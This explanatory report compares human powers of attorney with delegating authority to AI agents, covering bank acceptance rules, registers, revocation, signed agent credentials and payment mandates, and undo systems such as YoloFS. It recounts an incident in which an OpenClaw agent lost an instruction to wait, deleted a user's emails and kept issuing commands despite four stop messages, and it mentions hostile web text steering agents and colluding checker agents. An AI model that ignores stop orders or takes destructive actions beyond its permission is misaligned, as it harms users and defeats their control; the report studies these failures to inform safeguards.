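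On AmPermBench, much of the overlap in what reviewers missed came from the material they were given to read rather than from the models themselves. Yang and colleagues gave the same 143 out-of-scope actions to nine models, and every model missed at least 29% of them. A second model, even one from another company, can't apply a rule that nobody has written down. Showing the models the results of earlier tool calls cut the average miss rate from 9% to 2% when the request stated the rule, but brought no improvement when it didn't.

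For someone like Ellen, the most useful second check may therefore be one that works differently from the first. A card limit enforced by the bank will stop a $3,000 payment even if every model involved classifies it as Ellen's request.

### Several agents checking one another

An agent can also hand part of a job to other agents, which makes authority harder to trace. If Ellen's main agent tells a second agent to cancel her insurance, the second agent receives that instruction as though it came from its user, so anything it does to carry out the instruction looks authorised. Claude Code's reviewer therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it over, while the reviewer can still compare it with the user's request. The reviewer checks again when the second agent returns its work, in case hostile text misled that agent, but at that point it only adds a warning.

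Having many specialists check the same work can produce too many objections. *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* (2025) describes a system in which several AI agents looked for different kinds of fault in code. The system wrongly flagged half of the sound programs, often for problems, such as missing error handling, that didn't stop the code from working. Looser rules cut false alarms to 20%, but the system then caught only 42% of the faulty programs. These checkers looked for bugs rather than overreach, and newer models may do better, but a permission scheme that lets every specialist veto an action faces the same trade-off. Agents that are supposed to check one another could also collude to get around the rules, as complicit attorneys do.

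### Ellen's daughter as second approver

Ellen could instead ask her daughter to approve certain actions. If her daughter had to approve everything, she would get 20 requests a day on top of her own job and would probably soon stop reading them. Ellen might require approval only for new payees, payments above $500 and contracts that last more than a month. Her daughter would then get perhaps two or three requests a month, few enough to read properly.

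Each request should include the bill or contract itself, not just the agent's summary, and the payment service should block the payment until the daughter approves it.

Unlike Ellen's own "ask" rules, this arrangement could keep working if Ellen developed dementia. But if her daughter were on a long flight when the boiler broke, the agent couldn't pay a new plumber. Ellen could name a neighbour as a substitute who could approve urgent repairs up to $1,000, and exempt regular bills from the arrangement so that the electricity stays on while everyone is away.

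## Banks, registers and others who rely on the grant

A man goes to his mother's bank with a power of attorney she signed nine years ago and asks to move $60,000 out of her savings. The clerk has to decide whether the document is genuine, still in force and broad enough to cover this transfer. In the US there is usually no register the clerk can check, and the mother may be too ill to answer a phone call.

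The mother may lose her savings if the clerk accepts a bad power. But if the clerk refuses a good one, her son may be unable to pay her care home and may have to ask a court for guardianship. Banks left to decide for themselves have reason to be cautious, because they gain little from the transfer and might have to replace the money. In the survey of lawyers that preceded the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, 63% reported occasional difficulty getting powers accepted and 17% reported frequent difficulty.

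### The Uniform Act's bargain with banks

Section 119 of the Act protects anyone who accepts a notarised power in good faith. Unless they actually know otherwise, they can treat it as genuine, valid and still in force, and assume the attorney is acting within its terms. A bank with doubts can ask the attorney to certify the facts under penalty of perjury, or ask for a lawyer's opinion on a point of law. It can then rely on the certification or opinion without investigating further.

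In return, section 120 limits the bank's right to refuse. The bank has seven business days to accept the power or request one of these documents, and five more to accept once it has them. It can't insist on its own form, which a principal with dementia could no longer sign. If it refuses without a valid reason, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the legal costs. States can choose a narrower version that covers only powers written on the state's official form.

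In the Pennsylvania case *Vine v. Commonwealth* (2010), a woman in hospital after a car accident had marked a power of attorney with an X, and her husband used it to change her state pension. The state's highest court held that if she had lacked capacity, the power was void and the pension agency could not use its good faith as a defence. Pennsylvania's legislators later strengthened the protection for outsiders who rely on a power of attorney. That helps pension agencies and banks, but a wife in the same position would have to recover the loss from her husband.

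The Act's drafters knowingly put this risk on the principal, because a power that banks won't honour can't replace guardianship. But making powers easier to use at banks also helps a dishonest attorney. If the son at the bank has a valid power and plans to keep the $60,000, he can truthfully certify that his mother is alive and that she never revoked the power.

The Act also gives the bank little reason to investigate further, because it treats a bank as knowing only what the employee handling the transaction knows. If the bank's fraud team has noticed odd withdrawals but the clerk hasn't heard about them, the bank keeps its protection.

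The bank can still refuse the transfer if it believes in good faith that the son lacks authority for it. It can also refuse if it has reported suspected abuse to adult protective services, or knows that someone else has. A clerk who accepts that the son has authority but suspects abuse may have to either report him or allow the transfer.

### What a register adds

In England and Wales, a bank can check a registered power of attorney by viewing it with an access code that the principal or an attorney generates online. The Office of the Public Guardian reports 85% satisfaction with the part of this service that principals and attorneys use, but gives no figure for how often banks still turn these users away.

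A register can also tell people that a power exists. If Mrs F's care facility in Oregon had been able to look her up, it could have found out earlier who was responsible for her money. A search can also expose a forged power, or one that the principal has revoked, provided somebody has told the registrar about the revocation.

Critics worry that registration makes a bad power look approved, even though nobody in the English process vouches for the attorney's honesty. A clerk who sees a valid entry on a government website may be less inclined to ask why the money is going to the attorney's own account. Most of the attorneys whom the Public Guardian takes to court hold registered powers. Denzil Lush, the judge in many of those cases, said after he retired that he would never sign a lasting power of attorney himself.

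Registration also exposes private facts. A power of attorney shows whom an older woman trusts with her money, which could help a fraudster. The access code keeps the public from browsing the full document, but it also lets the principal and her attorneys decide who sees it. A sister who suspects her brother of misusing the power can ask for a search of the register, though she can't generate a code to see the terms.

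Registering a power of attorney in England and Wales has cost £92 since November 2025, so a principal who wants one for money and another for health pays £184 unless she qualifies for a reduction. Registration took an average of 45 working days, or about nine weeks, in 2025–26. Attorneys can't use the power until it is registered, and someone who signs after a frightening diagnosis may need help sooner.

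Demand has grown by an average of 19% a year over five years despite these burdens. The figures leave out people who gave up, so they can't show how many were deterred. Keilitz and colleagues found that concern about burdensome requirements had tempered most efforts by American state legislators to protect principals.

In 2017 the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended a national register, to be set up only once the states and territories had agreed on consistent laws and a standard document. Governments consulted on a design in 2021 and on more consistent financial powers in 2023, but the register remains a plan. Tasmania requires registration before an attorney can use an enduring power, while most other states require it only for dealings in land. A bank in Sydney may therefore have to interpret a document from Queensland with no central record to consult.

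Without consistent laws, the bank could use a national register to check that the Queensland power exists, but not to find out what it allows. The commission's plan to make the laws consistent first therefore makes sense, although it means that banks must wait for eight governments to agree.

### Banks as detectors

Banks can see withdrawals as they happen, which relatives and the Public Guardian usually can't. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In 2019, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau counted 63,500 such reports about the exploitation of older people in 2017, a year with an estimated 3.5 million incidents. If each report concerned a different incident, banks and other financial firms reported fewer than 2%.

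Reporting has grown since. FinCEN counted 155,415 reports in the year to June 2023, linked to about $27 billion in suspicious activity. That figure includes attempted transactions, so it isn't an estimate of what older people lost. About four-fifths of the reports concerned scams, usually by strangers, and the rest concerned theft by people the victims knew. Neither agency's totals show how many suspects held a power of attorney.

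Filing a report doesn't stop a payment. The report is confidential, so the victim's daughter won't hear about it. In fewer than a third of the reports in the 2019 study, the firm mentioned that it had also told adult protective services or the police.

Holding a payment is more direct. Under a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, a firm that reasonably suspects exploitation of a customer aged 65 or over can delay a payment for 15 business days, or up to 55 with extensions. Many states let banks do something similar. A hold gives investigators time before the money disappears, but a mistaken one could leave a care home unpaid for 11 weeks. The available counts of reports don't show how many thefts by attorneys such holds have prevented.

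Dishonest attorneys are also harder to catch than strangers. A new person gaining access to an old woman's account and making large payments is a classic warning sign, but an honest daughter may do the same in her first month as attorney. Keilitz and colleagues noted that banks had developed training to help front-line staff recognise exploitation. Training may help a clerk notice that a son won't let his mother speak, but it can't help much if he moves the money from his phone.

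### How an AI agent could prove its authority

AI agents must also convince third parties that they are acting for someone. An email provider that issues a token to an agent's maker knows that software is using the account. A shop without such an arrangement may see only a customer's browser and not know that an agent is using it.

*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, calls it impersonation when an agent logs in with the customer's password. It compares this to giving a friend your personal code for a nightclub. You can't cancel the friend's access without changing your own code, and the club can't tell which of you came in. True delegation requires a permission that the customer can revoke without changing her own access, and a record of who used it.

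South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to do this by extending the systems behind "sign in with Google" buttons. The agent would carry three signed tokens:

| Token | Source | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| User ID | The identity provider, such as Google | Who the user is |
| Agent ID | The agent's registration with that provider | Which agent this is, with any known capabilities and limits |
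| Delegation | The user, who signs it | What the agent may do, until when, and how to check for revocation |

Suppose Ellen wants her agent to deal with her electricity company. She signs in to her identity provider. She then registers the agent, or its maker registers it for her in the background. Finally, she signs a delegation token that lets the agent read and pay her bills until the end of the year. This token refers to the tokens issued at sign-in and registration, so a thief can't attach it to a different agent.

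When the agent contacts the electricity company, the company checks the signatures and confirms with the provider that Ellen's and the agent's identities are valid. It then checks that the delegation hasn't expired or been revoked, and that the request falls within it. If the agent tries to switch her to a different tariff, the company can refuse.

The agent's own limits can matter as much as the user's instructions. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal therefore treats the agent as a doctor and shows it everything, including a specialist's video that the agent can't process. The agent recommends a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning about missing information. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have requested that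 a human watch the video.

The proposal is a design, not a trial with real users and companies. It also has some of the drawbacks of a public register. Ellen might have to authorise the agent separately with each company, which takes time, and her identity provider could see which services the agent uses. South and colleagues suggest alternatives that would disclose only the facts each company needs but would take more work to build.

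### A signed mandate for a kettle

Permission to make payments needs more detail than a general permission. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard that Google donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its work to replace passwords. Version 0.2 added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is absent, under instructions the user approved earlier.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses a checkout mandate for what the agent is buying and a linked payment mandate for how it pays. According to the blog No Hacks, the checkout mandate goes to the shop and the payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each mandate starts "open", with the user's limits, and becomes "closed" when it refers to one final transaction.

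If Ellen's kettle breaks while she is away, she could sign open mandates that let her agent buy a new one for up to $60. When the agent finds one for $45, the closed mandates tie her permission to that order and payment. The shop and the payment companies make their own checks before the sale goes through. Each stage produces a receipt, and if Ellen disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence.

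This would give outsiders far more than they usually have today. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that current payment systems are designed for a person who is present at the checkout and do little to help prove what the user intended. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) likewise reports that shops, card issuers and card networks don't routinely share information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

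The industry hasn't settled on one solution. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has released its own draft framework for comment. Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are developing a broader standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). Until these efforts converge, a shop could have to interpret several kinds of document, much like the Sydney bank.

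### What a valid credential leaves open

If the software works as designed, a valid credential proves that somebody with Ellen's signing key approved certain limits, that nobody has altered them and that this agent is the one she named. It doesn't prove that buying this kettle is good for Ellen. Hidden text on a web page could lead the agent to choose a $58 kettle that leaks. The signatures would be valid and the price under $60, so every check would pass.

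The problem gets worse as the grant gets wider. Bucci and colleagues describe an agent that needs access to a user's money to pay bills the day before they are due. With that access, it could also put the money into a risky investment. Limits like those in Ellen's electricity rule would prevent the investment, but the agent could still pay a bill she meant to dispute.

A signature also doesn't prove that Ellen understood what she was signing. Neither the three tokens nor the mandates involve anyone like the English certificate provider, who could check this. That is reasonable for buying a kettle, but less so for giving an agent access to a pension for years. The shop's computer can't distinguish a signature from a nephew holding her phone from one she gave freely.

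Credentials do, however, let outsiders check limits they could not see before. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by an act she never authorised if the outsider reasonably believed she had authorised it. South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation would reduce the need to rely on appearances. If a shop could have read Ellen's $60 limit but still sold her agent a $300 coffee machine, it would have a weaker case for keeping the money.

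The same evidence could count against her. If she complains about the leaking kettle, the shop can produce a mandate that covers the purchase. She may still have the usual right to return faulty goods, but she would struggle to argue that she never authorised the purchase. As with section 119, making the grant easier to trust can leave the principal with the loss when someone misuses it.

### Must a shop let the agent in?

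A bank that refuses a valid power of attorney may have to defend its refusal in court. Shops have no similar duty to accept AI agents, and Amazon has tried hard to keep some of them out.

The main case concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued under anti-hacking laws. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out, finding strong evidence that it had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation after Amazon told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was suppressing a rival that threatened its advertising and upselling.

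On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

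McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court limited its ruling to the hacking laws and the facts before it. The ruling therefore doesn't give users a general right to send agents wherever they like. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In September the court left the ruling in place after Amazon asked for a rehearing.

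Ten days later, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon objected because Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see users' passwords. Amazon argued that apps that buy from other businesses, such as food delivery apps that order from restaurants, should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. The day after the block began, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied more on contract law.

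Meta may be in a weaker legal position than Perplexity. Muse runs on a cloud computer that Meta provides, so a court could decide that Meta, as well as the user, is accessing Amazon. Someone who asks both products to buy the same kettle probably won't know or care about this difference.

Amazon has a good argument that agents should identify themselves, because a shop that can't tell an agent from a customer can't check the agent's authority or block it if it malfunctions. Amazon's other motives are harder to separate from its business interests. An agent that ignores sponsored products may save the customer money and cost Amazon advertising revenue. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, thinks websites need to be able to repel hostile software but tend to claim more control than they need. He also thinks customers could break the rules by accident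 if every site set its own.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a compromise in which shops could exclude only agents that don't meet certain standards, including clear authorisation from the user, records that others can audit and a way to revoke access. If shops could exclude any agent, users and developers would have less reason to invest in good ones, which might later be blocked. But developers wouldn't bear all the costs of overloaded websites and leaked data if users could send any agent.

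Their economic model supports this arrangement, but its simulations use illustrative numbers and don't estimate what would happen at Amazon. They also accept that the right balance depends on the service. A shopping agent mostly handles its user's own information, while an agent in a messaging account also reads messages from the user's friends, who never agreed to that.

Certification would work much like section 120, with a duty to accept agents that have the right credentials. It would need a similar exception for suspected abuse, because a certified agent with a valid mandate could still be following a thief's instructions.

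## Ending the authority and repairing the damage

Suppose a widow discovers that her son has been using the power of attorney she gave him to pay his own bills. If she still has mental capacity, she can revoke it without going to court or giving a reason. But a revocation affects other people only once they know about it, so a signed letter won't stop her son or her bank if she leaves it in her desk.

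To end the authority, the principal first has to make her intention clear. Utah Code's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* (2024), the state's version of section 110 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, allows any method that gives clear and convincing evidence of what she wants, unless the document requires a particular one. A dated letter is therefore safer than a phone call.

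Signing a new power in favour of her daughter wouldn't by itself end her son's authority. Under section 110, a later power doesn't revoke an earlier one unless it includes a statement revoking it. The drafters wanted a principal to be able to keep one attorney for everything and appoint another just to sign the papers for the sale of a house far away. The widow could therefore believe she had replaced her son when both children had authority to act for her. Filing for divorce normally ends a spouse's authority automatically, but there is no such rule for a son who has fallen out with his mother.

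Next she has to tell her son, and then every bank, broker and care home that might honour the power. Taking the paper away from him doesn't help much, because the Uniform Act generally gives a photocopy or scan the same effect as the original. He may also have shown a copy to a bank she has never heard of.

### Payments after the revocation

Section 110 protects anyone who acts in good faith under a power without actually knowing that it has ended. What they do still binds the principal and, if she has died, her heirs. Suppose the widow signs her revocation on Monday morning, tells her son on Tuesday and tells the bank on Thursday. He withdraws $2,000 on three different days:

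| Withdrawal | Who knows about the revocation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday afternoon | Only the widow | It binds her as if the power were still in force |
| Wednesday | The widow and her son | The bank is protected, but she can claim the money from her son |
| Friday | The widow, her son and the bank | The bank can no longer rely on the power |

The rule is hard on the principal, but without it no bank could safely accept a power, since she might have revoked it an hour earlier. Without the rule, an honest attorney who paid the principal's plumber on Monday afternoon might also have to bear the cost personally. The court in *Drew v Nunn* protected the tradesman for a similar reason.

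California makes it even easier for outsiders to rely on a power. Under California's *Probate Code section 4305*, an attorney can sign an affidavit that he didn't know of any revocation when he used the power. For anyone who relies on the affidavit in good faith, it is conclusive proof that the principal had not revoked the power. The bank would therefore be protected even if the son lied in his affidavit on Wednesday.

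It can also be hard to tell a large bank that the authority has ended. If the widow's letter is still waiting at head office and the clerk at her local branch hasn't heard about it, the clerk can still pay her son and the bank keeps its protection. The widow should ask the bank to confirm in writing that it has blocked his access.

### When the principal can't revoke

A principal who has lost capacity needs someone else to challenge her attorney's conduct. Section 116 of the Uniform Act lets many people ask a court to review it, including her spouse, parents, descendants and likely heirs, her carer, a government agency that protects her welfare, and anyone else who can show sufficient interest in her welfare. A bank that has been asked to accept the power can also apply. The drafters made this list broad because they had given so few people the right to see the attorney's accounts.

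The court must dismiss the case if the principal asks, unless it finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the power of attorney herself. This stops children from overruling a mentally capable mother who is content with her choice of attorney. But a family may have to argue about her capacity before anyone examines how her money was handled, and a son she depends on may be able to persuade her to ask for the dismissal.

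A relative can also ask a court to appoint a guardian or conservator. Under an earlier model law, a guardian appointed to manage the principal's property could revoke the power, just as the principal could. The 2006 Act instead leaves the attorney in place unless the court limits or ends the authority. The drafters wanted to respect the principal's choice and discourage relatives from seeking guardianship only to get control of her money. A committee that prepared a version for Iowa in 2008 preferred to suspend the power automatically, unless the document or the court provided otherwise. The Act's rule works well if the judge has heard evidence of theft and removes the attorney at the same hearing, but if the judge overlooks the power, an attorney who is stealing keeps it.

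### What the Public Guardian can't do

In England and Wales, a worried relative doesn't have to start a court case, because the Office of the Public Guardian can investigate. But according to the Office of the Public Guardian's *Investigations at OPG* (2026), it can't investigate if:

- the principal still has capacity
- the principal has died
- someone has already revoked the power
- the attorney has stepped down.

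The agency can demand information from an attorney, but it must apply to the Court of Protection to have one restricted or removed. It can't recover money or prosecute anyone, although it can refer a case to the police.

A principal with capacity is supposed to revoke the power herself. This is reasonable if she can telephone her bank, but less so if she relies on her attorney for meals and is afraid of losing his help. She has capacity, so the agency will direct her to the police or the local council.

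When the agency is considering court action, it tells the attorney about the concerns and the option to resign. A resignation can protect the remaining money months before a judge could, but it also ends the agency's oversight of that attorney, so someone else has to pursue the money that is already gone.

The process is slow. Investigations took an average of 198 working days in 2025–26, 60 days longer than the year before. At the end of March 2026 the Office of the Public Guardian had 3,224 open investigations, a quarter more than a year earlier, and it was recruiting more investigators.

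Court action adds to the delay. A final order takes an average of 161 working days from the time the investigators sign off a case, or 72 if the attorney agrees to the order in advance. Adding the average investigation time gives about 17 months for a contested case and 13 for an agreed one. These totals are rough, because cases that go to court may take longer than average to investigate, and the agency also describes contested cases spending 12 to 18 months in the court system. An attorney who took £500 a week could take about £37,000 in 17 months. The court can make interim orders in urgent cases, but somebody has to recognise the urgency and apply.

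### Getting the money back

Under section 117 of the Uniform Act, an attorney who breaks the rules must restore the principal's property to the value it would otherwise have had. He must also repay any of her money spent on his legal fees, so he can't make her pay for both sides of the dispute. By this measure, Mrs F's grandson in Oregon would have owed her the roughly $100,000 he kept from the sale of her house.

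However, a court order can recover only what the attorney is able to pay. If he has spent the money on holidays, there may be nothing left to collect, and the family will still have paid a lawyer. The Office of the Public Guardian's performance measures cover its speed but not how much money principals get back, so they don't show whether removing an attorney usually leads to repayment.

Few criminal cases are brought in England and Wales, according to Boyce-Mann's *Financial Abuse*, a guide for lawyers on removing attorneys and deputies. Victims may be unable to give a clear statement, or may fear that a relative they accuse will abandon them. An attorney can also claim that the money was a gift made while the principal still had capacity, which is hard to disprove if she no longer remembers. A former police co-ordinator told Boyce-Mann that uniformed officers handle most of these cases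 and very often write them off as civil matters. He blamed a lack of training and victims whose capacity comes and goes or who don't want to take the case further.

David Eggleton is one attorney who did go to prison. His aunt appointed him in 2017, and between 2018 and 2020 he took around £600,000 from her, which he spent on cars, holidays and his mortgage. She learned that her care home fees were going unpaid and, because she still had capacity, revoked the power herself. In August 2024 a court sentenced him to five and a half years. Most of the safeguards worked because she could understand the warning sign, cancel the power and complain, but by then money had been leaving her account for about two years.

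John Wilcox, who had dementia, had appointed his step-granddaughter as his attorney. He was later found dishevelled in a hotel room with 16p in his bank account. She accepted a police caution for fraud.

### Four ways to end an AI agent's access

Ellen can disconnect her AI agent from an account in seconds, without writing to anyone. But a user who wants an agent to stop may need to do up to four separate things:

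| Step | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the running task | The agent's current work | Its access, and any tasks scheduled for later |
| Withdraw the credential | New requests to that account | Requests that the company has already accepted |
| End access passed to other agents | Work that the main agent handed over | Work those agents do for other people |
| Delete retained data | Copies held by the agent's maker | Copies that the agent has sent elsewhere |

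Stopping a task may only pause it. Willison (2026) notes that when scheduled tasks were introduced in Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork skipped them if the computer was asleep or the app was closed, then ran them automatically when the user came back. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, now similarly resumes some interrupted tasks after a restart, according to its *Release notes* (2026) for September. This is useful after a power cut, but a user who switched the machine off to stop the agent should check what the agent does when the machine comes back on.

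Withdrawing a credential is closer to revoking a power of attorney, and software can give notice much better than the post. If the electricity company checks with the token's issuer before acting on each request, it learns of the withdrawal at once. If it checks only the signature and expiry date, it may keep accepting a withdrawn token until that date, just as a bank may keep accepting a revoked power of attorney until it opens the widow's letter.

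Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing an agent's credential doesn't cancel requests it has already submitted. Suppose Ellen's agent submits a $140 payment to her insurer, the website stops responding and she disconnects the payment card. The agent can't try again, but neither she nor the agent knows whether the first payment went through. She has to ask the insurer, and until it answers she should treat the $140 as possibly spent.

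Access passed to other agents is harder to trace. If Ellen's agent has asked a second agent to compare insurance policies, the second may carry on after the first has stopped. MiniScope, a research system that Zhou and Zhang describe, cancels temporary tokens that depend on a permission the user has withdrawn. Another system they describe, VERA, keeps a map of who authorised whom. If Ellen and her husband had both authorised the same agent, VERA would let it keep working for him after she withdrew her permission.

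Deleting data has the most obvious limit, because it doesn't remove copies the agent has already shared. Ellen can ask the agent's maker to erase its copy of her tax return, but she can't recall a copy that the agent has emailed to an accountant. Removing an attorney leaves the same problem, because the attorney still remembers her account numbers and knows where she keeps the spare key.

### The agent that kept deleting email

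In February 2026, Summer Yue, the safety researcher whose case Yan recounted, had to stop an agent quickly. She is director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The fullest account is her own, which Willison (2026) reproduced with a description of her screenshots.

OpenClaw had worked well on a small test inbox, so Yue asked it to look at her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The real inbox was so large that the software had to condense its record of the session. The condensed record left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

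She was watching and tried to stop it from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the note "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" and an exception for a list of messages to keep. She finally ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and stopped it there.

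It isn't clear how much she lost. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a summary marked as AI-generated, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. A speaker quoted in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) said it was her entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. The commands in the screenshots were for Gmail, which normally keeps deleted messages in the bin for 30 days, so she may have been able to restore them.

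Two separate controls failed. The instruction to wait existed only as text that the software could discard. Her orders to stop probably failed for a related reason. Just afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that added "stop openclaw", "please stop" and the exact words "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. This suggests that her messages had previously reached the model as ordinary conversation, which it could ignore or not process in time.

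The new version still acts on these phrases only when they are the whole message. This makes sense because a user who writes "please stop the newspaper while we're away" doesn't want to shut down the agent. But someone in a panic may well write "please stop deleting my emails", which isn't an exact match either. A stop button that works outside the model would avoid the problem, provided it also worked from a phone.

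Yue called her part in it a "rookie mistake". Kate Crawford, the speaker Ahmed quotes, focused more on the companies' responsibility, warning of "accountability laundering", in which a company blames the algorithm. She wants audits that trace what went wrong and who was responsible. Both points are fair. Yue could have kept testing on a small inbox for longer, but most users know less about AI than she does, and they shouldn't have to choose the right words to stop a product made for the public.

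### No capacity, no knowledge or no time

Yue had the capacity to stop her agent and knew what it was doing, but it worked faster than she could reach it. A principal with dementia may have months to revoke a power but be unable to decide to do so. Other people don't act because they don't know there is anything to revoke. Mrs B in Queensland wasn't sure whether she had signed an enduring power, and Ellen's daughter may never have heard of her mother's agent.

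Each problem needs a different remedy. A faster stop button would have helped Yue but wouldn't help Ellen once she has dementia. A monthly list of connected accounts would help someone who had forgotten an old agent, but it wouldn't have saved any of Yue's email. Many people also wouldn't read the list, just as some Australian principals never review their power of attorney.

A person can also have more than one of these problems at once. If Ellen has dementia and her agent starts sending money to a stranger on a Friday night, she can't judge what is happening, her daughter doesn't know about it, and the account may be empty by Monday.

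### Access that expires

Automatic expiry mainly helps with grants that people have forgotten. If Ellen's permissions last twelve months and she stops using an agent at a random point in that period, its access will stay open for another six months on average, compared with about 15 days if they last 30 days. But she has connected five accounts, so monthly expiry would mean 60 renewals a year. She might soon renew them all without reading, for the same reason that programmers approve nearly every prompt.

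Durable powers of attorney generally shouldn't expire automatically, because a principal who has lost capacity can't renew one. The same problem applies to Ellen's AI agent once she has dementia, so it would be safer for its permissions to end at different times than all at once. The agent could lose the ability to sign contracts or pay anyone new after three months, but keep paying regular bills for a year.

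Someone also needs to know that the access is about to end. Under the Uniform Act, an attorney who resigns when the principal has lost capacity must tell the principal's guardian, if there is one, and any co-attorney or successor. If there is nobody in those roles, the attorney must tell the principal's carer, another person with an interest in her welfare or a protective agency. An AI agent's maker could likewise warn a person Ellen had named, a month before her permissions ran out.

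### Someone else who can suspend it

That person could also have the power to suspend the agent. This would differ from the daughter's role as second approver, because she wouldn't have to judge every new payee or contract. She would step in only if something looked wrong, and she couldn't spend any money herself.

Suspension suits a relative better than permanent removal because a mistake is easier to correct. If Ellen's daughter suspends the agent over a $900 payment to an unfamiliar company and then learns that the money was for a new boiler, she can lift the suspension. Getting her brother removed as attorney over the same payment would have been much harder.

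The power to suspend can also be abused. A son who resented his mother's spending could keep switching her agent off until she gave in. Section 116 lets a principal with capacity have a case against her attorney dismissed. Ellen should likewise be able to lift a suspension at once, but only while she has capacity, because after that a confused tap on "resume" would undo the protection.

The software can't tell when that change has happened. The Uniform Act deals with a similar question for powers that start only when the principal loses capacity. The principal can name someone to confirm the loss in writing, and if she names no one, a doctor can do so. Ellen could make the same arrangement for her agent while she is well.

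She should also decide which payments a suspension stops. Her daughter may hesitate to use one that stops every payment, in case the insurance lapses. If regular bills to known companies are still paid, her daughter can act on a suspicion straight away and investigate over the weekend.

A named person still has to notice the problem. Such a person couldn't have helped Yue, who was already watching and sent four messages in about three minutes without effect.

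### Changes that can be undone

When an agent works faster than anyone can react, the user's best protection may be a way to undo its actions. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, built a system for this called YoloFS. It sits between the agent and the computer's real files. When the agent changes or deletes a file, the result appears to the agent as usual, but the original stays untouched until the user accepts the change. The agent can't accept changes itself.

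YoloFS also saves the state of the files after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. If the agent sees that something has gone wrong, it can go back to an earlier state and try another approach.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a program meant to format code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks. In the remaining task, it inspected the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it.

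In the remaining three tasks, Claude Code saw the changes and accepted them. A script for publishing a program copied the source files to a new folder and then deleted the originals, and Claude Code took this to be a normal part of publishing. YoloFS held back the deletion so the user could still reject it, so the real files were safe at that point.

Whether they would have stayed safe depends on the user. A program answered the prompts in these tests, so the tests don't show how many people would have spotted the missing folder before accepting the changes. An explanation that convinced the agent might convince a tired user too. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and the damage would be harder to find among hundreds of legitimate changes.

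The system did not make ordinary work harder. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it needed the user's attention an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, because it could make changes inside the project without asking first.

Permanent losses were common in the 290 reports, so holding changes back could prevent a lot of harm. Delays would also work for some of what Ellen's agent does. Her email provider could keep anything the agent deletes for 30 days, in a folder that the agent can't empty. Her bank could hold payments to new companies until the next morning. Outgoing messages could wait for an hour, giving her a chance to stop one that accepts a two-year contract. The delays would sometimes be a nuisance, such as when a plumber wants a deposit before setting out.

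They would also protect her only if somebody used the time. If Ellen has dementia, the payment to a stranger would go out on Saturday morning instead of Friday night unless the bank also alerted her daughter.

YoloFS treats reading differently from writing because nothing can undo a disclosure. The user can mark certain files as off limits or have the system ask before the agent opens them. If nobody answers in time, the system denies access.
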